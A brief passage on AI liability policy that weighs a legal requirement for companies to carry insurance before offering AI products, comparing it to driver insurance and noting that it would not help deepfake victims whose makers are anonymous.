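A legislature could require companies to carry insurance before they offer an AI product to the public, as nearly every American state does for drivers. That would help people with claims like those against Character.AI, whoever trained the model, but it would not help the target of a deepfake whose maker is known only by a username.
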